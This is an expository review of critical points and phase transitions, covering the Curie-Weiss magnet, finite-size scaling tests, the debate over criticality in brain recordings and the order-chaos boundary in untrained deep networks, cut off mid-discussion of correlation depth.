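# Critical Phenomena in Neural Networks and the Use of Small Models to Study Them

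## What a critical point is and how one is tested for

In physics, a critical point is a setting, such as a temperature, at which a material passes continuously from one phase to another. Near that point, the material's fluctuations grow very large and most of its microscopic details stop mattering. Physicists worked out the theory for fluids and magnets over roughly a century, starting in the 1870s. Researchers have since applied the term to both biological and artificial neural networks. Neuroscientists ask whether cascades of firing neurons are critical. Deep learning theorists find a boundary between order and chaos in untrained networks. Other researchers use the term "phase transition" for the moment when a network starts to generalize, or for the size at which language models suddenly manage a task that smaller ones fail.

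These are separate claims about different systems, and the quality of the evidence varies a great deal. Much of the evidence comes from small models, which are cheap enough for one research group to train many times. The systems people most want to know about are far larger, and a company usually trains each of them once. Judging any of the claims takes some physics, a standard set of tests and a little machine learning vocabulary.

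### Phases and the ways they change

A phase is a range of conditions in which a system behaves in one qualitative way. Iron, for example, is magnetic when cool and loses its magnetism when hot. The control parameter is the quantity an experimenter varies, here the temperature. The order parameter is the quantity whose value distinguishes the phases. For iron, it is the magnetization. For a fluid, it is the difference between its density and its density at the critical point (Kadanoff, *Theories of Matter*, 2010).

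Boiling is a first-order transition. The density jumps because the stable state changes from liquid to vapour, two separate states that coexist at the boiling point. In 1869 Thomas Andrews found that in carbon dioxide this jump shrinks as the temperature rises and disappears at 31.1 °C and 73 atmospheres. A transition without a jump, at which fluctuations grow without limit, is called a continuous transition, and the point where it happens is a critical point.

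Near that point the clear fluid turns milky. Marian Smoluchowski and Albert Einstein traced the effect to unusually large fluctuations in density, which scatter light. The patches of denser and thinner fluid also grow. Their typical size is the correlation length, the distance over which a fluctuation in one place tends to go with a fluctuation in another. The correlation length diverges at a continuous transition and stays finite at a first-order one, so only continuous transitions are critical in the strict sense. In *Criticality in the brain*, Cocchi, Gollo and colleagues (2017) apply this distinction to neuroscience, pointing out that a system that noise pushes back and forth between two stable states may look erratic, but its jumps lack the scale-free statistics of a critical system.

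A crossover is a rapid change that, unlike a transition, stays smooth however large the system becomes. Much of what follows is about telling the two apart, because they can look the same on a single plot.

### The Curie-Weiss magnet

One model is simple enough to show nearly all of this by hand. The Curie-Weiss magnet consists of N spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Every spin interacts equally with every other, so each one feels a pull toward the average of them all, while heat flips spins at random. Call the average m. A single spin under that pull has a mean value of tanh(m Tc/T), where T is the temperature and Tc the critical temperature. Since all the spins are alike, this mean has to equal the average we began with:

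m = tanh(m Tc/T)

Kochmański, Paszkiewicz and Wolski (2013), in *Curie-Weiss magnet*, solve the equation by plotting both sides against m. The left side is a straight line of slope 1. The right side is a curve that starts with slope Tc/T and then flattens. Above Tc, the curve starts out shallower than the line and meets it only at m = 0, so the magnet has no net magnetization. Below Tc, the curve starts out steeper and also meets the line at a positive value of m and at the corresponding negative value. At T = 0.9 Tc, the positive value is about 0.525, since tanh(0.525/0.9) is about 0.525. About 76% of the spins then point one way and 24% the other.

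The magnetization m shrinks as the temperature approaches the critical temperature Tc, from about 0.17 at 0.99 Tc to 0.017 at 0.9999 Tc. It falls tenfold when the distance to Tc falls a hundredfold, so m goes to zero as the square root of that distance. The power, 1/2, is called a critical exponent.

The fluctuations also have an exponent. Above Tc the average of m is zero, but at any moment a finite magnet has some small imbalance. Kirsch (2019), in *The Curie-Weiss model*, proves that N times the mean square of m tends to 1/(1 − Tc/T) as N grows. This limit is 2 at twice the critical temperature, 11 at 1.1 Tc and 101 at 1.01 Tc. At thermal equilibrium, this scaled size of the fluctuations equals, up to a factor of temperature, the susceptibility, which measures how strongly the magnetization responds to a weak outside field.

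Real materials have exponents that differ from the Curie-Weiss value of 1/2. In Andrews's carbon dioxide data, the density jump vanishes with an exponent near 1/3. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of spins that interact only with their neighbours. *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* (2011), a review of simulation methods, gives its magnetization exponent as 1/8 in two dimensions and about 0.33 in three. The match between the fluid and the three-dimensional magnet is an example of universality. Systems with the same exponents and scaling functions form a universality class, and a system's class depends on a few broad features, such as the number of dimensions. The Curie-Weiss value comes from mean-field theory, in which each part responds only to the average of the rest, and it is exact for the Ising model in four or more dimensions.

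The Curie-Weiss magnet, like many artificial networks, has no defined distance between its units. It therefore has no correlation length, and its size can be measured only by the number of spins.

The same model has a crossover instead of a critical point when a weak magnetic field is added, say a constant 0.01 inside the tanh. The magnetization still drops quickly with temperature, from about 0.56 at 0.9 Tc to 0.11 at 1.1 Tc, but it never reaches zero, and the curve has no kink even for infinitely many spins. Kochmański and colleagues point out that there is no critical point in a field of any strength.

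### What a finite system can show

Only a magnet with infinitely many spins can have a kink in its magnetization or an infinite susceptibility. Kadanoff's argument for this starts from the free energy, which determines every thermodynamic property and comes from the logarithm of a sum with one exponential term for each arrangement of the spins. With N spins there are 2^N arrangements, so the sum has finitely many terms. A finite sum of smooth positive terms is smooth, and so is its logarithm, which means no finite system can have a true singularity. A lump of iron has so many atoms that nobody could detect the rounding of the kink, but the rounding is hard to miss in an experiment with a few hundred units.

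The rounding follows its own laws, which make critical points testable. Kirsch shows that at exactly Tc, m multiplied by N^(1/4) settles into a fixed distribution as N grows, with a density proportional to exp(−x⁴/12). The typical size of m, ignoring its sign, is then about 0.91 N^(-1/4). This gives 0.29 for 100 spins and 0.09 for 10,000, a drop by a factor of about 3.2. The drop would be tenfold if the spins were independent, but it is smaller at Tc because they fluctuate together.

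Simulators compute the susceptibility as N times the variance of |m| so that it has a peak. They use the absolute value because a finite magnet below Tc occasionally flips its overall direction, and these flips would otherwise dominate the variance. The peak's height grows as N^(1/2), and the range of temperatures over which the transition is blurred shrinks as N^(-1/2), so going from 100 to 10,000 spins makes the peak ten times higher and the range ten times narrower.

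Testing for a critical point requires measuring how the curves change as the system grows, because a single size isn't enough to show whether one exists. With 100 spins, the magnet that has a critical point and the magnet in a weak field, which has none, both give smooth falling curves. A steep curve isn't sufficient evidence either, since a logarithmic or coarsely sampled axis can make a gradual change look abrupt.

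### The sequence of tests

Finite-size scaling means inferring the behaviour of an infinite system from several finite ones. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a small network learning modular addition and presents it as a sequence of tests, each of which can fail in its own way. The later tests mean little if the earlier ones have not been passed.

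The experimenter first needs a size variable that makes the system bigger without making it a different kind of system. In a magnet this is the number of spins, but in a network the choice is much less obvious. Bi and colleagues reject width, depth and parameter count because, they argue, changing them produces a different class of model, and they enlarge the task instead. That seems stricter than necessary, since a theory that specifies how the weights should shrink as the layers widen does define a single family of networks. But anyone who claims that networks of different sizes belong to one family has to show it. If the larger system has a different bottleneck or training recipe, comparisons across sizes are invalid.

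The next requirement is an order parameter, which must take distinct values in the two phases and change more sharply as the system grows. If the curves for larger systems are no steeper than those for smaller ones, the claim fails this test. A score that merely rises with performance is a poor candidate. Bi and colleagues argue that training loss and test accuracy measure a network's output but not how its internal representation is organized.

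The third test uses the Binder cumulant, a ratio built from averages of the order parameter:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets stand for averages over many snapshots. Well above Tc, the fluctuations follow a bell curve, for which U is 0. Well below Tc, m sits near one of two opposite values and U is 2/3. (Some authors rescale the ratio so that it runs from 0 to 1.) At Tc, the powers of N cancel between top and bottom, so large systems of every size give the same value, about 0.27 for the Curie-Weiss magnet. The curves of U against temperature for different sizes therefore cross at Tc. In practice the crossings drift somewhat, and the experimenter has to check that they converge as the sizes increase. *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) notes that curves with no shared crossing count against a continuous transition and may indicate a crossover.

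Another test is how the height of the susceptibility peak changes with the system's volume V. The height grows in proportion to V at a first-order transition, grows as V to some power below 1 at a continuous one, and levels off at a crossover (*Critical point in the QCD phase diagram*, 2015). The best-known example of a peak that levels off comes from quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks and the gluons that bind them. In a simplified version with only gluons, the peak grows in proportion to volume, which means the transition is first-order. *Lattice QCD* (2014) reports that this growth disappears when quarks are included at their physical masses. In that test, the peak's height and width stayed the same across volumes that differed by an order of magnitude, according to *QCD Thermodynamics* (2007). The change from ordinary nuclear matter to a hot plasma of quarks and gluons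 is therefore a crossover, at least when matter and antimatter are in balance, as they are in these calculations.

Growth over a few small sizes can also mislead. *Scaling Analysis of Chiral Phase Transition for Two Flavors of Kogut-Susskind Quarks* reports that the peak rose with volume on lattices up to 16 sites across, about as a first-order transition would require, but concludes that this rise would probably disappear on larger lattices. The powers themselves can also be hard to tell apart over a narrow range of sizes. In the two-dimensional Ising model, the peak grows as the number of spins to the power 7/8, which is close to the power of 1 that marks a first-order transition.

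Data collapse is a stricter test. If the transition is continuous, the curves for all large sizes should coincide when the axes are rescaled by the right powers of system size. For the Curie-Weiss magnet, plotting N^(1/4)|m| against N^(1/2)(T − Tc)/Tc should put every size on the same curve. When Tc and the exponents are unknown, the experimenter adjusts them to make the curves agree as closely as possible. *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* does this for the two-dimensional Ising model, using lattices from 64 to 512 spins on a side, and obtains exponents of 0.9985 ± 0.0011 and 1.750 ± 0.002, where the exact values are 1 and 7/4. Including a smaller lattice, 32 spins on a side, moved the estimate of Tc about three error bars away from the exact value. The test fails if no choice of exponents makes the curves agree within their errors, or if the best choice keeps changing as the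 experimenter removes the smaller sizes. A collapse judged only by eye is weak evidence because the fit has two or three adjustable parameters.

The last test is whether the transition is first-order or continuous. Near a first-order transition the two phases coexist, so a histogram of the order parameter has a separate peak for each phase, and the Binder cumulant develops a negative dip that deepens with system size. Such findings would rule out a critical point in the strict sense even if the system passed the peak-growth test. A negative dip alone does not show that a transition is first-order. *The SU(N) Heisenberg model on the square lattice* (2008) reports a slightly negative cumulant in a quantum magnet, but the dip stopped deepening as the lattice grew and the histogram kept a single peak. The paper concludes that the transition is almost certainly continuous.

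It is also easy to mistake a first-order transition for a critical point. *Weak first order transition in the three-dimensional site-diluted Ising antiferromagnet* (2007) describes a magnet whose correlation length at the transition is very large but finite. Samples no larger than that length appear critical. Results that pass the crossing and peak-growth tests but don't settle the order of the transition are therefore evidence for a transition, but not yet for a critical point.

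### Networks and how they train

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable settings, called weights. The input, such as a picture or a sentence turned into numbers, passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function such as tanh to the total. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in each layer.

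Training searches for weights that give a low loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of training examples. Gradient descent changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest and repeats this thousands or millions of times, usually using a small random batch of examples at each step. Many recipes add weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step and so discourages large weights. A network can fit its training set by memorizing it, so it is said to generalize only if it also does well on examples outside that set.

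Most current language models use a design called the transformer, which handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between positions in the sequence, in proportions that the network computes from the text, and ordinary layers then process the result. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token.

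A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the training examples. Runs that differ only in their seed form an ensemble, which is used like repeated snapshots of a magnet. The average of the measured quantity across runs gives the order parameter, and its scatter gives the susceptibility. Bi and colleagues trained networks with 50 seeds at every setting, but caution that this susceptibility describes the spread between runs and is not a literal thermodynamic response. Fluctuation and response are linked in a magnet at equilibrium because the temperature and the energy of each arrangement determine its probability, and gradient descent does not guarantee such a relationship for trained networks.

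In optimization, "critical point" usually means any set of weights at which the gradient of the loss is zero, whether a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. In this report, such a set of weights is always called a stationary point. In the magnet, for example, the solutions for m are stationary points of the free energy and exist at every temperature, but only one temperature is critical.

### What researchers vary

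Claims of criticality in neural networks concern at least five control parameters:

- Weight variance, the spread of the random starting weights. It matters for how signals travel through a network before any training.
- The amount of data, either as a number of examples relative to the size of the network or as a fraction of all the examples that exist.
- Training time, in steps of gradient descent.
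- Sampling temperature, the number by which a language model's raw scores are divided before they become probabilities. Low values make the output nearly deterministic, and high values make it close to random.
- Model size, usually the number of weights.

A result about one of these transitions is not evidence about the others. A network whose starting weights are exactly at the boundary between order and chaos may go through no transition as its training set grows. If a language model's text changes character at some sampling temperature, that does not show that the model trained near a critical point.

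Training time and model size are also awkward control parameters. Physicists let a magnet settle at each temperature before measuring it, but a network in the middle of training has not settled. Its loss can fall abruptly without a phase transition, because training can move slowly across a flat region of the loss surface and then reach a steep one. Model size is awkward because the tests need to vary size while holding the control parameter fixed. A plot of ability against number of weights already uses size as the control parameter, so someone who sees a transition there has to name another quantity to scale.

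Brains raise a different difficulty because they have no obvious parameter to tune. Much of the work on neuronal avalanches, which are cascades of activity, therefore appeals to self-organized criticality, in which a system's own dynamics carry it to a critical point without outside tuning. *A Curie-Weiss Model of Self-Organized Criticality* (2013) shows that the idea is at least coherent. In its model, feedback from the spins adjusts the temperature automatically, and the total magnetization then fluctuates as N^(3/4), as in the ordinary magnet at Tc. Experiments are needed to determine whether living neurons have feedback with the same effect.

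## Criticality in brains

The critical brain hypothesis holds that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, works near a continuous transition between activity that dies out and activity that spreads and sustains itself. Supporters argue that a network near this point can respond to the widest range of inputs and carry the most information. Erdi and Ribeiro (2026), in *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems*, call the idea influential but "continuously debated". Most of the debate is about how to interpret recordings from small patches of tissue, and it starts from a simple model of how activity spreads.

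### The branching process

Suppose that each neuron that fires causes, on average, σ others to fire at the next step. If one neuron fires at the start, the expected number active is σ after one step, σ² after two, and so on. The whole cascade is called an avalanche, and for σ below 1 its mean size is

1 + σ + σ² + … = 1/(1 − σ)

The mean avalanche size is 10 neurons at σ = 0.9 and 100 at σ = 0.99. At σ = 1 the mean is infinite, although every avalanche still dies out. Above 1, an avalanche in an infinite network has some chance of never stopping. If the number of neurons that each neuron triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent rare events, that chance is about 2% at σ = 1.01 and 18% at σ = 1.1. This chance grows continuously from zero, so it can serve as the order parameter, with σ as the control parameter. The mean avalanche size behaves like a susceptibility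 and diverges in the same way as the fluctuations of the Curie-Weiss magnet.

At σ = 1, the probability of a large avalanche of size s falls as s^(−3/2). An avalanche ten times larger is about 32 times rarer, and the distribution is a straight line on a log-log plot. Durations also follow a power law, with exponent 2. Just below σ = 1, the size distribution follows the same 3/2 law up to a cutoff and then falls exponentially. In the Poisson case, the cutoff is around 190 neurons for σ = 0.9 and 20,000 for σ = 0.99. If an experiment only registers avalanches smaller than the cutoff, it is hard to distinguish a network near the critical point from one exactly at it.

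### Avalanches in a dish

*Neuronal Avalanches in Neocortical Circuits* (Beggs and Plenz, 2003) reported the first avalanches of this kind in living tissue. Beggs and Plenz grew seven slices of rat somatosensory cortex, the area that handles touch, on arrays of 60 electrodes spaced 0.2 mm apart. After about four weeks, they recorded each culture for at least ten hours. Each electrode picked up the local field potential, the combined electrical signal of the cells around it. A sharp negative peak in this signal indicates that many neurons fired together. They divided the recordings into bins of a few milliseconds and defined an avalanche as a run of active bins between two empty ones.

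Avalanche sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 1.50 when measured by the number of electrodes and 1.49 when measured by summed voltage. The durations had an exponent near 2. A direct estimate of σ from the first two bins of each avalanche gave 1.04 ± 0.19 for avalanches that began at a single electrode. Picrotoxin, a drug that blocks inhibition between neurons, destroyed the power law and left mostly very small and very large events.

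These numbers match a critical branching process closely, but the size exponent depends on the width of the bins, because wide bins join separate avalanches and narrow bins split single ones. Beggs and Plenz set the width to the average interval between successive events on the array, about 4 milliseconds. This rule is a choice, though a sensible one, and it gave the same exponent when they dropped electrodes to increase the spacing. The error bar on σ also includes 0.9, where the model's power law would extend to sizes well past 60.

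The power law broke off near 60, the number of electrodes, and the break moved when Beggs and Plenz analysed only half or a quarter of the array. They concluded that the power law would continue indefinitely on an infinite array. This resembles finite-size scaling, except that they varied the size of the recording window while the network stayed the same.

### Moving the tissue off balance

If the critical point has advantages, pushing a network away from it should make the network perform worse. According to *Does the brain's E:I balance really shape long-range temporal correlations?*, the ratio of excitation to inhibition is the usual candidate for the brain's control parameter, and drugs can change this ratio.

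In *Neuronal Avalanches Imply Maximum Dynamic Range in Cortical Networks at Criticality*, Shew, Yang and colleagues (2009) treated cultures of rat cortex and midbrain with either a pair of drugs that weakened excitation or picrotoxin, which weakened inhibition. They used a number, κ, to measure how each distribution of avalanche sizes differed from the 3/2 law. A κ of 1 means a match, lower values mean too few large avalanches, and higher values mean too many. The average κ was 1.14 for untreated cultures, 0.81 with weakened excitation and 1.51 with weakened inhibition.

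They then applied electric shocks of different strengths and measured the dynamic range, 10 log₁₀(Smax/Smin), where Smin and Smax are the strengths that produce 10% and 90% of the range of responses. The dynamic range was greatest when spontaneous activity formed avalanches with κ near 1.

Osame Kinouchi and Mauro Copelli predicted such a peak in 2006, and adding a weak, steady input to the branching model helps explain it. Below σ = 1, average activity rises in proportion to the input, so a ninefold increase in response requires a ninefold increase in input, which gives a dynamic range of about 9.5 decibels. At σ = 1, activity rises only as the square root of the input, so the same increase in response requires an 81-fold increase in input, and the dynamic range doubles to about 19 decibels. Above σ = 1, the network's self-sustained activity masks weak inputs.

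Shew, Yang and colleagues (2010), in *Information capacity and transmission are maximized in balanced cortical networks*, measured information in networks treated with the same drugs. They turned each avalanche into a grid of ones and zeros, with one digit for each electrode, and calculated the entropy of the patterns, which is high when a network produces many different patterns about equally often. Entropy peaked at κ = 1.16 ± 0.12. The responses also carried the most information about the strength of the shock at an intermediate balance of excitation and inhibition.

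This is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the experimenters changed the tissue instead of only observing it. But a peak at an intermediate setting doesn't require a critical point. Shew and colleagues give a simpler reason to expect a peak. Neurons all fire together with too much excitation and hardly fire with too little, and both reduce the variety of patterns. On the critical account, the best setting should also coincide with the 3/2 law, and it roughly did. All the cultures sat on arrays of the same size, however, so these experiments can't show whether the peak sharpens as the network grows.

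### Power laws without a critical point

Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe have argued that power laws also arise in networks that are not critical. A hidden variable can be enough to produce one. For example, avalanche sizes might follow an exponential distribution whose decay rate changes with the animal's level of arousal. If that rate is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the pooled distribution of sizes s falls off as 1/s² for large s. Other distributions of the rate give other exponents, including 3/2.

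Destexhe and others analysed recordings from cats, monkeys and humans in *Avalanche Analysis from Multielectrode Ensemble Recordings*, and their results give a reason to take this seriously. The sizes of avalanches of individual neurons' spikes never clearly followed a power law. Avalanches of negative peaks in the local field potential appeared to follow one, but so did avalanches of positive peaks, which are less directly connected to firing, and stricter statistical tests confirmed neither result. *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches* reaches the opposite conclusion from rat and monkey recordings. A power law with an exponent near 1.5 fitted those field-potential avalanches better than exponential, lognormal and gamma distributions did, but this comparison does not rule out a mixture like the one above.

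Supporters have since turned to a test that uses three exponents. Keith Hengen, a neuroscientist at Washington University in St. Louis, concedes in WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019) that simple power laws "can pop out of random noise", and calls the relation between exponents "the only true signature of criticality" so far. If sizes have exponent τ, durations have exponent τₜ, and the average size of an avalanche grows as its duration to the power γ, then at a critical point

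(τₜ − 1)/(τ − 1) = γ

For the branching process, this gives (2 − 1)/(3/2 − 1) = 2. *The scale-invariant, temporal profile of neuronal avalanches in relation to cortical γ–oscillations* (Miller, Yu and Plenz, 2019) reports a value close to 2 in awake monkeys. Avalanche activity rose and fell along a parabola, and parabolas of different durations collapsed onto one curve after rescaling.

The relation is a harder test than a single power law, but Hengen's description of it seems too strong. If an avalanche's duration nearly determines its size, and durations follow a power law for whatever reason, a change of variables produces the relation. The relation therefore rules out noise in which size and duration are unrelated, but not every process away from a critical point. Finding a value of 2, along with the predicted parabola, is more informative.

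### Missing neurons and undecided transitions

Even a large array samples a tiny fraction of the cells in the cortex. A recording of one neuron in a hundred, chosen at random, will miss about 90% of avalanches that involve ten neurons and 37% of those that involve a hundred. Larger avalanches can appear as several smaller ones when activity passes through unrecorded cells. Both effects change the measured exponents.

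Supporters can use incomplete sampling to explain unexpected results. *Subsampled Directed-Percolation Models Explain Scaling Relations Experimentally Observed in the Brain* does so by sampling only part of a network simulated with directed percolation, a standard model of activity that either spreads or dies out. Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026), in *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, argue that narrow fields of view miss overlapping avalanches and make the cortex look subcritical. They imaged thousands of neurons across a wide area of visual cortex in awake mice and found overlapping subnetworks at various distances from the critical point, with those linked to arousal closest to it. Sampling is a real problem, but researchers could use it to explain away almost any exponent unless they state beforehand how much their sampling should shift the result.

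It's also unclear which transition the brain would be near. The exponents 3/2 and 2 are mean-field values, shared by many models with enough long-range connections, so finding them reveals little about the mechanism. Identifying the universality class would require finite-size scaling over a wide range of system sizes. Complete wiring diagrams (connectomes) of small animals don't provide that range. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers can't scale it up to 30,000. Simulations on such a network allow a power-law fit over only a narrow range of sizes, and several classes may fit equally well.

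*Modeling neuronal avalanches and long-range temporal correlations* puts the transition at the onset of collective oscillations, in a model whose exponents vary continuously. Copelli and colleagues also looked for a transition between asynchronous and synchronous firing. Quanta Magazine (2019) reports that in awake mice recorded by other researchers, the neurons mostly fired asynchronously, away from the proposed critical point. Copelli acknowledged the difficulty and suggested that poor sleep during the experiment might have affected the mice. Wang, Siebenhühner and colleagues (2023), in *Critical-like Brain Dynamics in a Continuum from Second- to First-Order Phase Transition*, consider a more basic alternative, that slow feedback on neuronal activity could make the transition first-order, with the network switching between two states.

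### Outside input and quasicriticality

In the branching model, a network with σ below 1 eventually falls silent, but living cortex stays active because the senses and other brain regions keep sending it signals. This input acts like the weak field on the Curie-Weiss magnet and turns the transition into a crossover. If input alone makes one neuron in 10,000 fire at each step, about 1.4% of a large Poisson network is active at σ = 1, where activity would otherwise die out.

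John Beggs and the physicist Gerardo Ortiz therefore favour a weaker claim, quasicriticality. Quanta Magazine's *Brains May Teeter Near Their Tipping Point* (2018) describes it as the idea that the brain works best near the critical point but not exactly at it. The susceptibility then has a finite peak, and a network can stay close to that peak even though it can never reach a true critical point. More input should lower the peak, which experiments can test.

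*Neocortical activity is stimulus- and scale-invariant* reports near-critical statistics in the visual cortex of awake mice whether they saw a dark screen, a moving grating or a film of natural scenes. Visual input evidently doesn't remove the power laws. But each recording covered about 100 neurons for 13 minutes, too little data to distinguish a critical network from a quasicritical one.

### Criticality as a set point

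Hengen and Shew (2025) give the broadest version of the hypothesis in *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, a review in *Neuron*. They propose that development, plasticity and homeostasis (the processes that keep a body's internal conditions stable) all steer the healthy brain toward criticality, and they support this with a meta-analysis of earlier work. In WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*, Hengen calls criticality "the optimal computational state of the brain" and says that brain scans can measure how close a person's brain is to it.

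Clinical studies offer partial support. *Emergent critical oscillations in motor cortex of Parkinson's patients* lists reports linking Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia, depression and epilepsy to departures from criticality. It also cites findings that sustained attention moves a healthy brain away from criticality, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single best state. Pooling many datasets can show that a pattern is common, but it can't show that the pattern comes from criticality if non-critical networks can also satisfy the measure used for each dataset.

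### Models fitted to recordings

Researchers also look for evidence of criticality without using avalanches, by fitting a model from statistical physics to a recording and measuring how far the fitted parameters are from a critical point. A related approach is to vary a parameter in the calculation, without changing the brain itself. In *Universal organization of resting brain activity at the thermodynamic critical point*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2013) varied a quantity equivalent to temperature for monkeys and humans at rest, and found that the susceptibility and specific heat diverged near the brain's actual state.

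Carcamo and Lynn (2026), in *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons*, show why results of this kind may be hard to avoid. They took 146 recordings from mice, most with between 1,000 and 10,000 neurons, and measured the average activity m and the total strength of correlations χ in each. They then found the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet that reproduced both numbers, treating an active neuron as a spin pointing up and a silent one as a spin pointing down. The model has a coupling λ, which corresponds to Tc/T, and a field h, and its critical point is at λ = 1 and h = 0. The recordings differed in brain region and recording method, and their correlations varied almost a hundredfold, yet all the fitted models had λ of at least 1 and h close to zero.

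The susceptibility explains this. Near a critical point, a small change in the field causes a large change in the magnetization, so a small region of parameters covers a large region of possible measurements. Fitting a model infers parameters from measurements, so very different measurements lead to nearly the same parameters. The effect grows with the number of neurons.

In Carcamo and Lynn's approximate formula for large populations, the fitted field gets closer to zero as the population grows, even if the measurements stay the same. For a recording in which 5% of neurons are active on average (m = −0.9) and χ is 10, the field is about −0.019 for 100 neurons, −0.0032 for 1,000 and −0.00045 for 10,000. Making the correlations five times stronger in the largest population only changes the field to −0.00036.

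A fitted model close to a critical point is therefore weak evidence that the tissue is critical, since many strongly correlated recordings would produce such a model even if the tissue were not. The fits do depend on the data, because when Carcamo and Lynn shuffled each neuron's activity to destroy the correlations, the models were no longer near criticality. *Defining and measuring proximity to criticality based on univariate time series* objects that measuring nearness by the distance between fitted parameters depends on an arbitrary choice of how to write the model.

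The fits also don't lead to the continuous transition that the critical brain hypothesis needs. In the example above, λ settles near 1.64, well above 1, where changing the sign of h makes the magnetization jump. This is a first-order transition. Carcamo and Lynn call this whole line of transitions critical, but in the strict sense only its endpoint at λ = 1 is. All 146 recordings collapse toward the first-order line, and the model accounts for their correlations by switching between two opposite states. For 1,000 neurons in the example, the model predicts that about 95% are active together roughly 0.3% of the time, which is implausible for a healthy cortex.

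Carcamo and Lynn acknowledge that the Curie-Weiss model misses many features of neural activity. They expect the same concentration of parameters in richer models but have demonstrated it only in this one. Their result also does not call the drug experiments into question, because Shew and colleagues measured how living tissue performed before and after a change in its balance of excitation and inhibition, rather than inferring its state from a fitted model.

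## Order and chaos in untrained deep networks

Theorists can calculate a critical point for an untrained deep network, whereas neuroscientists have to infer one from recordings. The control parameter is the variance of the random starting weights. If the variance is low, each layer makes different inputs more alike, and a deep enough network gives nearly the same output for all of them. If it is high, successive layers pull similar inputs apart until their outputs look unrelated. Researchers call the boundary between these two phases the edge of chaos.

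The theory began with recurrent networks, in which signals can loop back. In 1988 Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers solved a model in which every neuron sends signals to every other through random connections of overall strength g. With infinitely many neurons, activity dies out when g is below 1 and fluctuates chaotically when g is above 1. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) describes the transition at g = 1 as continuous and shows that the number of independent directions in which small disturbances grow is proportional to the number of neurons. Earlier examples of chaos in systems with many parts, such as billiards with many particles, had no smooth passage from regular to chaotic motion, according to *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks* (2024). Part of the model's appeal comes from later work, cited in *Statistical field theory for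 neural networks* (2019), showing that networks process information best close to the onset of chaos.

D'Inverno, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Deep Information Propagation* that unrolling a recurrent network through time gives a deep network whose layers all share the same weights. Depth then takes the place of time.

### Two inputs on their way down

*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) adapted the 1988 method to layered networks. Each layer has n units, and each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σw²/n. Each unit also has a random constant, called a bias, with variance σb². Dividing the weight variance by n keeps a unit's total input about the same size at every width. Related rules help researchers reuse training settings across widths.

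A unit's total is a sum of many independent random terms, so in a wide layer the totals also follow a bell curve with mean zero. One number, their variance q, is then enough to describe the strength of a signal. If h is the nonlinear function that each unit applies, the variance in the next layer is

q_next = σw² E[h(√q z)²] + σb²

Here z follows the standard normal distribution and E is the average over z. As the signal goes deeper, q settles at a value q*.

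A second input has the same variance once both signals have settled, and what remains is how similar the two are. Their correlation c is 1 if the two signals are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It changes from layer to layer as

c_next = (σw² E[h(u₁) h(u₂)] + σb²) / q*

where u₁ and u₂ are bell-curve variables with variance q* and correlation c. Poole and colleagues found that in tanh networks q usually settles within about 4 layers, while c needs about 20. It is therefore reasonable to treat q as already settled when following c.

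Identical inputs always stay identical, so c = 1 is a fixed point of this recursion. The phase depends on what happens to two inputs that are almost identical. Write the small difference as ρ = 1 − c. Each unit stretches or shrinks a small difference by the slope of h at its current input, and the random weights then multiply the squared difference by σw² on average. So each layer multiplies ρ by

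χ = σw² E[h′(√q* z)²]

where h′ is the slope of h. If χ is below 1, the two signals merge, and the network is in the ordered phase. If χ is above 1, they separate, and it is in the chaotic phase. The boundary is at χ = 1, that is,

σw² E[h′(√q* z)²] = 1

### The boundary in three cases

The easiest case is tanh without biases. For σw below 1, every signal shrinks toward zero, where tanh has slope 1, so χ is σw². The boundary is at σw = 1, which matches the g = 1 of the 1988 model. This case is a little misleading, however, because c does not change smoothly across the boundary. Without biases, two different inputs lose all their correlation in a deep enough network for any σw above 1, even 1.001.

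Biases restore the smooth change because every input receives the same biases, which makes the signals more alike. With tanh and σb = 0.3, the boundary moves to σw ≈ 1.396, where q* ≈ 0.76. Many units then operate where tanh has started to flatten, so the weights must be larger to make up for the smaller slopes. Just above the boundary, c settles slightly below 1, where the effect of the shared biases balances the separating effect of the weights.

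ReLU, a popular alternative to tanh, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope is 1 for half the inputs and 0 for the other half, so E[h′²] is 1/2 and the boundary is at σw² = 2. This setting, called He initialization, is the usual starting point for ReLU networks. Without biases, q is multiplied by σw²/2 at each layer. Over 50 layers, it falls by a factor of nearly two million if σw² is 1.5, and grows by a factor of 70,000 if σw² is 2.5.

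In a ReLU network, the transition is in the size of the signals, not their similarity, because the correlation between two inputs rises toward 1 with depth whatever the value of σw. Two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three and about 0.996 after a hundred.

### How far information travels

Once the correlation c is close to its final value c*, the remaining distance |c − c*| shrinks as e^(−l/ξ), where l is the number of layers passed and ξ is the correlation depth. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) introduced ξ and showed that it diverges at the boundary. In the ordered phase ξ = −1/ln χ, which goes to infinity as χ approaches 1. On either side of the boundary, a network much deeper than ξ loses the information about how similar its two inputs were. In the ordered phase all pairs end up with correlation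 1, and in the chaotic phase all pairs of different inputs end up with the same lower value.

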